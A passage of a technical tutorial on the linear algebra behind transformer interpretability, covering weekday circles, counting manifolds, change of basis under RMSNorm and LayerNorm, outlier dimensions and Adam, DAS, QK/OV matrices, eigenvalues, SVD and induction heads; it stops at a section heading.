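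The strongest evidence is an experiment on predicted times. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, which changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far along a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the weekday plane.

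Weekdays now look more like seven arrows with fixed angles between them than like a continuous ring. They may be an easy case for this view, since there are only seven and each has its own name. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for later work.

### A count on a curve

The number of characters in a line of text is closer to a continuous quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit.

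A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from the activation's dot product with a single direction, accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. To confirm that the model uses the curve, they took a line of 42 characters and replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

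Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would not work, one of which is precision. If the counts from 1 to 150 were equally spaced along one direction, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalisation makes such differences in length hard to use. Vectors along a curve can all have similar lengths and still be distinguishable.

The other reason is that attention heads compare vectors by dot products. If the model stored the current position and the line width as plain numbers, their product would be 2,450 at position 49 in a 50-character line and 3,000 at position 30 in a 100-character line, although the end is much further away in the second case. No threshold on the product could therefore identify a nearly full line. If the values lie on a curve instead, a head can rotate the positions so that each one lines up with a slightly larger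 width. The dot product is then large only when the end of the line is near.

The curve can also be described in terms of ordinary features. The researchers found ten that together trace it closely, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features with the same hill-shaped response in openly available models. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, also found a curve in how a model represents its estimate of the average of a series of numbers. The best direction for reading the estimate changes as the estimate grows, so no single direction works for all values.

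### How far the arrow picture holds

Curved features count against "one feature, one direction", but Olah argues that they can still be linear in the more important sense that features add and scale. Every point on the circle of days has an arrow from the centre through it, and a stronger "Tuesday" can lie further out along its arrow. The whole plane can also add to other features if it is nearly at a right angle to them. Engels and colleagues accept this and note that the shape they found is closer to a cone than to a circle, with the radius growing as the feature gets stronger. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that a failure of addition or scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board".

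Gupta and colleagues ran two other experiments that bear on this, though for a different purpose. They took web excerpts that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The text before the day mostly shifted all seven activations by the same vector without changing their arrangement, as addition predicts. They also wrote prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". As the balance between the two days became more even, activations moved inwards along one day's arrow, to 21% to 27% closer to the centre than for a definite day. That fits scaling, if strength here means confidence.

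Scaling may fail for a different kind of feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes "value-coding" features, where the position along a direction is a coordinate and not an amount of anything. For example, Tuesday's first coordinate in the table of days is 0.62, and doubling it to 1.24 doesn't give a stronger Tuesday or any other day.

The arrow picture is therefore safest for properties that a text can have more or less of, such as sentiment, and riskiest for quantities and cycles, where a good linear fit can hide a curve. To check for a curve using only subtraction and the dot product, you can average a model's activations for each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and find the angle between the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Tuesday to Wednesday. The angle is 0° if the days lie on a straight line, about 51° if all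 seven lie evenly around a circle, and 120° if the days' vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another.

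## Bases and change of basis in the residual stream

In the tiny network with "French" and "formal" directions, using the two feature directions as axes changes the activation's coordinates from (1, 3) to (3, 1), and each number then stands for a feature. Much of interpretability is a search for axes like these. In theory, the axes the computer uses to store residual stream activations are clearly no better than any others, but trained models only partly fit this theory.

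### Jennifer's coordinates

3Blue1Brown's *Change of basis*, chapter 13 of the linear algebra series, introduces a friend called Jennifer whose basis vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 1) in our coordinates. When Jennifer describes a vector as (−1, 2), she means −1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1), which we would call (−4, 1). The lesson says that "space itself has no intrinsic grid." The square grid in the videos shows our choice of basis, and Jennifer would draw a slanted one.

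A matrix A with Jennifer's basis vectors as its columns converts her coordinates into ours, and its inverse, A⁻¹, does the reverse. Here A⁻¹ has columns (1/3, −1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and it sends our (3, 2) to her (5/3, 1/3). An inverse exists only if the basis vectors are independent and their number equals the dimension of the space. Sparse autoencoder dictionaries usually have far more vectors than dimensions, so they are not bases.

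Matrices need translating too. Let M be a quarter turn anticlockwise, which in our coordinates has columns (0, 1) and (−1, 0). To apply it to a vector that Jennifer calls (1, −1), you take three steps:

1. A translates her (1, −1) into our (3, 0).
2. M turns (3, 0) into (0, 3).
3. A⁻¹ translates our (0, 3) into her (1, 2).

Since matrix products run from right to left, the single matrix that does all this for her is A⁻¹MA. Changing the basis changes a matrix's entries but not the transformation it represents, so this is still a quarter turn, though few people would recognise it from its columns, (1/3, 5/3) and (−2/3, −1/3). 3Blue1Brown describes the expression as "a mathematical sort of empathy", where M is the transformation as we see it and the outer matrices supply the shift in perspective.

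### Changing the basis of a whole model

If we ignore normalisation for now, we can use any invertible matrix A to change the basis of the residual stream without changing the model's outputs.

1. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by A on the left. This includes the token vectors, the position vectors, and the last matrix and constant vector of every attention and MLP layer. The stream is the sum of these writes and A preserves addition, so a stream that used to hold x now holds Ax.
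2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by A⁻¹ on the right. This includes the query, key and value matrices, the first matrix of each MLP layer and the matrix that scores the next token. A matrix W that used to produce Wx now produces (WA⁻¹)(Ax), which is still Wx.

Each layer therefore works with the same numbers as before and writes the same vector in new coordinates, and the final scores do not change.

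For example, suppose a stream of two numbers holds (3, 2), and a layer reads it with the one-row matrix (2, −1), giving 6 − 2 = 4. Let A have columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that A⁻¹ has columns (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the stream by A gives (5, 2), and multiplying the row by A⁻¹ on the right gives (2, −3), so the reading is still 10 − 6 = 4. If the layer then adds (1, 1) to the old stream, it adds A(1, 1) = (2, 1) to the new one. The streams become (4, 3) and (7, 3), and both readings are 5.

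If M is the combined effect of a value matrix and the output matrix after it, M becomes AMA⁻¹ in the new coordinates. This is Jennifer's formula with A and A⁻¹ swapped, because here A converts old coordinates to new ones.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) use this argument to explain why researchers at Anthropic had expected the stream to have no **privileged basis** (a set of axes that the architecture or training makes special). In the example, the first coordinate was 3 in one model and 5 in the other, though both models are the same function. A claim about what the first coordinate means would have to be false for at least one of them.

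### Normalisation allows only rotations and reflections

Real transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it, which rules out most choices of A. Many newer models use **RMSNorm**, which divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. This equals the vector's length divided by a constant, so for this argument you can treat RMSNorm as dividing by the length.

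The vector (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8), and applying the A from the last example to that gives (1.4, 0.8). Applying A first gives (7, 4), and dividing by its length, about 8.06, gives (0.87, 0.50). The results differ, so multiplying the reading matrices by A⁻¹ no longer undoes the change. With a quarter turn in place of A, both orders give (−0.8, 0.6).

A quarter turn works because its matrix is orthogonal and so keeps all lengths. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves the general case in a few lines: if Q is orthogonal, Qx has the same length as x, so it doesn't matter whether you divide before or after. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) makes the same restriction in its proofs, which use any invertible matrix for models without normalisation and only orthogonal ones for models with it. (You could also double the whole stream, since the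 division removes the factor.)

Jennifer's basis fails this test. Her vectors have different lengths and are not at a right angle, so moving a model with RMSNorm to her coordinates would change its output. Nanda and Smith ask newcomers, in a bonus question, how changing to an orthonormal basis, with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, differs from any other change of basis. The effect on RMSNorm is a large part of the answer, and chapter 13 doesn't cover it.

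RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain, so it treats the axes differently. You can remove the gains first by multiplying them into the next matrix. For example, a matrix row of (1, 4) with gains of 2 and 0.5 gives the same result as a row of (2, 2) without gains. *QuaRot* (2024), a compression method, begins with this step.

GPT-2 small uses **LayerNorm**, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1), and so makes that direction special, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Rotating a vector before subtracting the average can therefore give a different result from rotating it afterwards. For example, subtracting the average from (1, 3) gives (−1, 1), which a quarter turn sends to (−1, −1). Turning (1, 3) first gives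 (−3, 1), and subtracting the average then gives (−2, 2).

This restriction can also be removed. Subtracting the average is a linear step, so *SliceGPT* (2024), another compression method, builds it into the neighbouring matrices. That leaves only RMSNorm, which allows every orthogonal Q again.

### Functions that act on each number separately

Inside an MLP layer, the basis can't be changed freely in this way. The function in the middle is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and the result depends on whether a rotation comes before or after it. Turning the vector (1, −1) a quarter turn anticlockwise gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and the same turn then gives (0, 1). Changing the surrounding matrices can't make up for this difference in general, because ReLU discards different information in the two cases.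 GPT-2 small uses a smoother function, which causes the same problem.

| Part of the model | Changes of basis that leave the output alone | Special axes in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream without normalisation | Any invertible matrix | None |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains moved into the weights | Orthogonal matrices | None |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains moved into the weights | Orthogonal matrices that keep the all-ones direction in line | One direction |
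| Queries and keys of a head in GPT-2 | The same orthogonal matrix for both | None |
| Middle of an MLP layer | Little more than reordering the coordinates | All of them |

You can reasonably ask what the 1,500th of the 3,072 activations in the middle of an MLP layer represents, but if only the architecture matters, the same question about the 300th of the 768 coordinates in the residual stream should have no interesting answer.

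### Outlier dimensions

In 2022, Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers, called **outlier dimensions**, were up to 20 times as large as any other. Large features are unsurprising, but there is no obvious reason for them to lie along the axes. In 1,280 dimensions, a feature in a random direction has a component of only about 1/36 of its length along each axis.

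Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights and a residual stream of 1,280 numbers. They counted any number above 6 or below −6 as an outlier and found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions in a typical layer.

They also measured **kurtosis**, which does not depend on a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the differences between each number in the activation and their mean, divided by the square of the average squared difference. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a list of one 1 and 99 zeros has a kurtosis of about 98. If each feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of each feature, and of sums of features, look like draws from a bell curve, so the kurtosis should be 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations, which showed that the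 extreme values were tied to the original axes. However, a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are ordinary.

They then ruled out two possible causes. One was LayerNorm, which they replaced with RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates, a version that has no preferred axes. The model performed equally well, and the outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

The other possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose accuracy when they add large numbers to small ones, so training might favour giving large features their own coordinates. But rotating the finished model's weights changed its error much less than retraining from a different random start did.

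Two other models in the study had rotations built in. One applied a single fixed rotation whenever a layer read from the stream and undid it whenever a layer wrote. The other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and both had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream. In the coordinates the layers used, however, the outliers reappeared with the single rotation and nearly vanished with separate rotations. Outliers therefore seem to build up when all the layers share the same axes, and the model doesn't need them to perform well.

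That left Adam, the standard algorithm for training the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by a running estimate of that weight's usual gradient size, which makes the result depend on the axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves along (3, 4), whatever axes you use. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1). If you rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates, not (1, 1).

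Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by elimination and said plainly that they hadn't proved it.

### Later evidence on Adam

Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a model with 12 million weights on simple children's stories, with and without Adam. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients while treating every direction alike. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error, so they used a small model.

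Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a broader comparison on a GPT-2 model with about 130 million weights. They also built OrthoAdam, which applies a random rotation to the gradients, runs Adam's calculation in the rotated basis and rotates the result back. The models below all use a modified softmax that lets a head give almost no attention to any token. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

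| Training algorithm | Normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | RMSNorm, one gain | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times as long | RMSNorm, one gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent, 8 times as long | RMSNorm, one gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
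| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The first five rows support the view that Adam causes the outliers. OrthoAdam is the best evidence, since it keeps Adam's speed and removes only its dependence on the weights' own axes. But in the last two rows, the outliers return in full when the normalisation has a gain for each coordinate. They also returned, with a kurtosis of 323, when Kaul and colleagues restored the ordinary softmax.

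Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can appear without separate gains. The OrthoAdam results show that outliers can also appear without Adam's usual axes. Caples and Neuhaus say they proved "conclusively" that Adam is the primary cause. That is probably true of their small model, but it is too strong a claim for transformers in general.

Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Adam depends on the axes. No training rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient can treat all rotations alike, and Adam squares each entry. ReLU breaks the freedom to choose a basis inside an MLP layer for the same reason.

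Singh tested this on the queries and keys inside attention heads. He made pairs of small transformers that computed exactly the same function but whose heads used different axes, then trained both models in each pair on the same data in the same order. With gradient descent, the two models stayed equivalent except for rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as a pair that differed only by a tiny random disturbance. By the end, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. The experiment confirms that Adam can turn an arbitrary choice of axes into a real difference between models, though it doesn't measure outliers in the residual stream.

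Adam may also benefit from the usual axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the space of weights, though some structured rotations do no harm or even help. Elhage and colleagues saw no harm from rotation, but they rotated only the residual stream. Kaul and colleagues rotated the gradients of every set of weights and saw almost none, so the harm must depend on details of the rotation that nobody has fully worked out.

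### Do outlier dimensions do anything?

If Adam creates the outliers by accident, removing them should be harmless. *S2D* (2026) takes this view and describes their extreme size as mostly an artefact of training. Qiu, Huang and colleagues disagree in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026). In several large models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, they found a few fixed coordinates that are large for almost every token. One of these in the largest Qwen3 model is coordinate 1,423.

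They argue that the network uses these coordinates to control the size of all the others. RMSNorm turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into itself, but it turns (1, 1, 1, 9) into about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 1.96), so one large number shrinks the other three. The gain RMSNorm applies to an outlier coordinate is often tiny, around 0.006 compared with an average of 1. That would reduce the 1.96 to about 0.01, leaving the large number with almost no direct effect on the next layer.

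To test this, they trained models with two billion weights and capped the values in the stream. A cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, by 0.006, and training broke down at a cap of 100. They then added small gates in the attention layers and after each normalisation to give the models another way to rescale. With the gates, the largest value in the stream fell from about 6,000 to 430, and the loss fell by 0.013.

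The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kaul and colleagues' models did equally well without outliers, but they had a modified softmax and a single gain shared by all coordinates. A network with a separate gain for each coordinate can make its activations huge in one direction and then cancel them with a tiny gain, but only if that direction is an axis. That would explain why outliers returned under OrthoAdam when the separate gains were restored. Adam may better explain how outliers settle on particular axes, and rescaling may better explain why the network keeps them. No one has yet tested both ideas in the same models.

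In either case, an outlier dimension is a poor candidate for a feature such as "this text is French". Coordinate 1,423 is large whatever the text is about, so its value carries little information about the text. The residual stream has privileged axes in practice, but this doesn't justify interpreting its coordinates one by one.

### Rotating a model to compress it

Engineers use the freedom to rotate the stream in quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each number with fewer bits. An outlier can ruin the precision of every other coordinate. Four bits allow only 16 values, and if those values have to reach as far as 20 to cover the outlier, they are so far apart that 1 and −1 both round to zero.

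A rotation spreads the outlier across the coordinates. For example, one orthogonal matrix sends (20, 1, −1, 0) to (10, 9, 11, 10). The length stays the same, but the largest number falls from 20 to 11, so the 16 values can sit nearly twice as close together. With 1,280 coordinates, a rotation can spread a single value of 20 evenly, leaving about 0.56 in each. *QuaRot* rotates a model this way before storing it in four bits and adjusts the weights to match, so the rotation itself doesn't change the output.

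Other methods choose the rotation for different purposes. *SliceGPT* rotates the stream so that it can delete whole rows and columns of the matrices, *La RoSA* (2025) makes more of the activations negligible so that the model can skip them, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) looks for axes in which the weights fit a more compact form. All of these methods would fail if the derivation were wrong. They could also mislead interpretability researchers, since two released copies of the same model could behave identically and have no coordinates in common.

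Outliers are an unreliable guide to how much quantisation will harm a model. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights with six algorithms. Muon, a newer rival to Adam, gave the lowest ratio of the largest number to the median, and Shampoo gave the highest. At 760 million weights, the Shampoo and Muon models had the same loss before conversion to four bits, but afterwards the Shampoo model averaged 59.3% across three benchmarks and the Muon model 50.0%.

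Shampoo's result is also hard to reconcile with the theory about axes. Singh classes both Shampoo and Muon as algorithms that respect rotations, so neither should favour the stream's axes as Adam does. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) did find fewer outliers with algorithms of Shampoo's general type, in models of up to seven billion weights. The difference might come from the architecture, since Vlassis and colleagues used a more recent design. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam directly and got a mixed result, with lower kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks. Changing the training algorithm clearly affects outliers, but the algorithm's symmetry alone doesn't predict by how much.

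### Learning a basis

If the stored axes mean little, you can look for better ones. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced **distributed alignment search** (DAS), which learns a change of basis that makes part of an activation match one step of a proposed algorithm.

It builds on a swap test, in which you run the network on one input, replace part of its activation with the same part from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Earlier versions of the test swapped whole coordinates, which works only if the network represents each step of the algorithm in its own separate coordinates.

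Geiger and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The network treats the two inputs as a vector, rotates it by 20°, adds the resulting coordinates, and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8.

- **Swapping a stored coordinate:** for the input (0, 1), the activation is (−0.34, 0.94). For (1, 1), it is (0.60, 1.28). If the first coordinate held the first input, copying 0.60 into the first activation should produce "true". The sum is only 1.54, so the output is "false".
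- **Swapping after a change of basis:** turn both activations back by 20°, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Now copy the first coordinate, which gives (1, 1), and turn the result forward again. The sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

The network had stored the first input all along, but not on a coordinate axis. The second procedure is Jennifer's formula again, which translates a vector into another basis, applies a transformation there, and translates the result back.

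In this example you can see that the angle should be 20°. In a larger network, DAS finds the orthogonal matrix by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting only the rotation until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. The researcher still has to propose the algorithm and choose which layer to examine and how many dimensions each step gets.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the second have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). They proposed that the network works out whether each pair is equal, then compares the two answers. In the first layer, which has 16 coordinates, DAS found a rotation for which every swap had the predicted effect, a score of 1.00. The closest match that used whole coordinates scored 0.73, and a search through groups of neighbouring coordinates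 reached 0.60.

That layer uses ReLU, so its axes are privileged, but the two equality judgements did not line up with them. A privileged basis lets single coordinates carry meaning, but training may not produce coordinates that do.

DAS can also find apparent structure in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights. No rotation helped when the layer was small, but when it was many times larger than the input, DAS had so many directions to choose from that it found rotations that raised the score above chance. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions also gives DAS many directions to search, so a high score is more convincing when the same search fails on a random network of the same size.

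## Matrices as transformations: composed weights, rank and singular values

Chapter 4 of the linear algebra series teaches that the product of two matrices is the single matrix that applies one map and then the other. Jennifer's formula A⁻¹MA relies on this. Interpretability researchers use the same idea to work out, from a model's weights alone, what one part of a transformer can pass to another.

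### Virtual weights

Layers in a transformer communicate only through the residual stream. If an early layer writes to the stream with a matrix O and a later layer reads from it with a matrix R, the product RO maps the early layer's numbers directly to the later layer's input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the entries of such a product **virtual weights**, because they connect the two layers although the model never stores them.

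Suppose the stream has two numbers, and an early neuron (one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer) writes its value times (1, 2) to the stream. A later neuron that reads with the row (3, −1) receives 3 − 2 = 1 times that value, so the virtual weight from the early neuron to the later one is 1. If the later neuron reads with the row (2, −1) instead, the virtual weight is 2 − 2 = 0, and it receives nothing directly from the early neuron.

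In GPT-2 small, the virtual weights between two MLP layers form a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, with about 9.4 million entries. The layers can be far apart, because what one layer adds stays in the residual stream until another layer cancels it. Some neurons may do this, since they write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read.

Virtual weights describe only the direct route between two layers. The earlier layer also affects the layers in between, which then write to the residual stream. Normalisation rescales each activation by a different amount, so virtual weights are a better guide to relative sizes than to absolute ones.

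### Where a head looks and what it copies

Multiplying matrices also reduces the four matrices of an attention head to two. An attention score is the dot product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, where x and y are the activations at two positions. Moving W_Q to the other side of the dot product gives x · (W_QᵀW_K y). Apart from the constants and the division by 8, the score therefore depends on a single matrix, W_QᵀW_K, called the **QK matrix**, which determines where the head attends.

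The value matrix and the output matrix always act one after the other, so they can be multiplied into a single matrix, the **OV matrix** W_O W_V. It determines what the head copies into the residual stream from the positions it attends to. In GPT-2 small, both merged matrices are 768 by 768. Computing with them is much slower, but they are easier to interpret because they leave out the queries, keys and values, whose axes are arbitrary.

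Here is a toy head for a stream of two numbers, with queries, keys and values of just one number each.

- **Looking:** if the query matrix is the row (1, 0) and the key matrix is the row (0, 1), the QK matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). When the current token has the activation (3, 1) and an earlier one has (2, 5), the query is 3, the key is 5 and the score is 15.
- **Copying:** if the value matrix is the row (1, 1) and the output matrix is the column (2, −1), the earlier token's value is 2 + 5 = 7. With all its attention on that token, the head writes 7 × (2, −1) = (14, −7). The OV matrix, with rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1), gives the same result in one step.

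Attention heads can make an odd kind of mistake because they use one matrix to choose where to look and another to choose what to copy. Elhage and colleagues trained small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. In a one-layer model, a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK matrix leads both "in" and "at" to attend to "keep". The OV matrix then acts only on "keep", so it favours "mind" and "bay" in the same proportions after either word.

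### Rank, null space and determinant

The 768-by-768 OV matrix has 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because everything it copies passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. The rank and the dimension of the null space, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero, add up to 768, so the null space has at least 704 dimensions.

In the toy head, the value is the sum of the two coordinates, so (1, −1) and all its multiples go to zero. These multiples form a line, which is the null space. Every output is a multiple of (2, −1), so the rank is 1.

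Rank limits what a head can write as well as what it can read. All its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, so different heads can use separate parts of the residual stream. The QK and OV matrices can have different null spaces, so a feature can affect where a head attends without being copied, or be copied without affecting where the head attends.

GPT-2 also adds constants at each step. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) absorbs them into the matrices by giving every activation an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The QK matrices still have rank 64, but the OV matrices then have rank 65, because the constant part of the output can lie outside the other 64 dimensions.

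Chapter 6 of the series teaches the determinant, the factor by which a matrix changes areas or volumes. A head's OV matrix flattens 768 dimensions into at most 64, which leaves no 768-dimensional volume, so its determinant is zero. For the toy head, it is 2 × (−1) − 2 × (−1) = 0. A determinant of zero means the matrix has no inverse, so you can't reconstruct the stream from what a head copies. The determinant is zero for every head in GPT-2 small, so it can't help you tell one head from another. The nonsquare matrices have no determinant.

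A matrix can have a determinant very close to zero and still lose no information. For example, a matrix that shrinks every vector in 768 dimensions by 10% has a determinant of about 7 × 10⁻³⁶. A newcomer can spend less time on the determinant chapter than on the next one, which covers rank and null space.

### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

Many heads raise the score of the token they attend to, which helps a model repeat words from earlier in a text. To detect these heads from the weights, Elhage and colleagues multiply the OV matrix on one side by the token vectors and on the other by the matrix that scores the next token. The result has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry shows how much attending to one token changes the score of another.

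An eigenvector of this matrix is a mixture of tokens that maps to a multiple of itself. If its eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the mixture raise their own scores as a group. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive ones suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy, which agrees with direct inspection of the entries.

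For any two matrices A and B that you can multiply in both orders, AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. This makes the calculation feasible, because a 64 by 64 matrix can replace a 50,000 by 50,000 one. In the toy head, if A is the column (2, −1) and B is the row (1, 1), then AB is the OV matrix, with eigenvalues 1 and 0, and BA is the single number 2 − 1 = 1.

The eigenvalue test for copying can give a false positive. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive. Yet attending to the first token changes the scores by (−1, 2), so the first token lowers its own score. This can happen because eigenvectors need not be at right angles. Here they are (3, −2) and (1, −1), about 11° apart. Elhage and colleagues give the same warning and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

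Eigenvalues also leave out much of what a matrix does. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) sends (0, 1) to (10, 0), a vector ten times as long. But it sends (10, 0) to zero, and both its eigenvalues are zero, so someone who checked only the eigenvalues might conclude that it does nothing. A head with this OV matrix would read the residual stream's component along the second axis and write it, ten times larger, along the first. This is plausible behavior, since a head that passes on information about an earlier token may need to keep it separate from information about the current one.

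### The singular value decomposition

The SVD measures how much a matrix stretches vectors, regardless of the direction it sends them in. *Advanced Linear Algebra*, a course from the University of Texas at Austin, describes it as possibly the most important result in linear algebra, but too advanced for an introductory undergraduate course. That may be why Sanderson's series leaves it out. But anyone who has watched the chapters on matrices as maps can follow its geometry.

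The SVD of a matrix M is UΣVᵀ, where Vᵀ is the first rotation or reflection, Σ is the stretch and U is the second rotation or reflection. The amounts of stretching are the **singular values**, which are never negative. In the plane, M turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes.

For example, let M have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1). The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. Every matrix has such a set of inputs, and an SVD finds them. The first input grows by a factor of about 6.71 and the second by about 2.24, and these factors are the singular values. Scaled to length 1, the inputs and outputs are the **singular vectors**.

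You can also write the SVD as a sum with one term for each singular value. Each term takes the dot product of the input with one input vector, multiplies it by the singular value, and scales the matching output vector by the result. Keeping only the k terms with the largest singular values gives the best rank-k approximation, the one with the smallest total squared error in its entries. In the example, the first term alone is the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). Its errors are 1.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 5, the square of the dropped singular value.

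| Matrix, by rows | Eigenvalues | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (−1, −1), the toy head | 1 and 0 | 3.16 and 0 |
| (−1, −3) and (2, 4), the false positive | 2 and 1 | 5.46 and 0.37 |
| (0, 10) and (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| (3, 0) and (4, 5) | 5 and 3 | 6.71 and 2.24 |
| (0, −1) and (1, 0), a quarter turn | No real ones | 1 and 1 |

The two matrices of rank 1 show the difference most simply. The toy head reads with (1, 1) and writes along (2, −1). Its nonzero eigenvalue is the dot product of these vectors, 2 − 1 = 1, while its nonzero singular value is the product of their lengths, √2 × √5 ≈ 3.16. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) reads with (0, 1) and writes along (10, 0). These vectors are at right angles, so both eigenvalues are 0, but the nonzero singular value is 10. Eigenvalues therefore depend on whether a head writes in the direction it reads from, which suits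 a test for copying, while singular values measure how strong its effect is, whatever direction it writes in.

Eigenvalues are the same in every basis. Singular values stay the same only under rotations and reflections, but those are the changes of basis that RMSNorm allows in the residual stream.

### Heads that build on other heads

The 2021 framework is best known for **induction heads**, which complete repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Mary Smith" and later says "Mary" again.

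1. At "Smith", a head in an early layer looks back one position, and its OV matrix adds information about "Mary" to the stream there.
2. At the second "Mary", a head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. The key at "Smith" now contains information about "Mary", so the two match and the score is high.
3. The later head's OV matrix copies "Smith" and raises its score as the next token.

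The second step depends on the later head's QK matrix times the earlier head's OV matrix. If that product were zero, the later head could not use what the earlier one wrote. Here the earlier head affects the later head's keys, but an earlier head can also affect a later one's queries or values. Induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model cannot rely on which words usually go together.

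"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures how strongly two attention heads connect by the Frobenius norm of the product of their matrices, relative to the norms of the two matrices. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

Elhage and colleagues later corrected an error in this calculation. Their software had reordered the matrices to save time. This kind of reordering preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For the toy head, AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalue, but AB has a norm of √10 ≈ 3.16 and BA has a norm of only 1. The error affected one diagram. The corrected version still shows the link between induction heads and the head that looks back one position, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that looks at the last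 several tokens.

### Reading singular vectors

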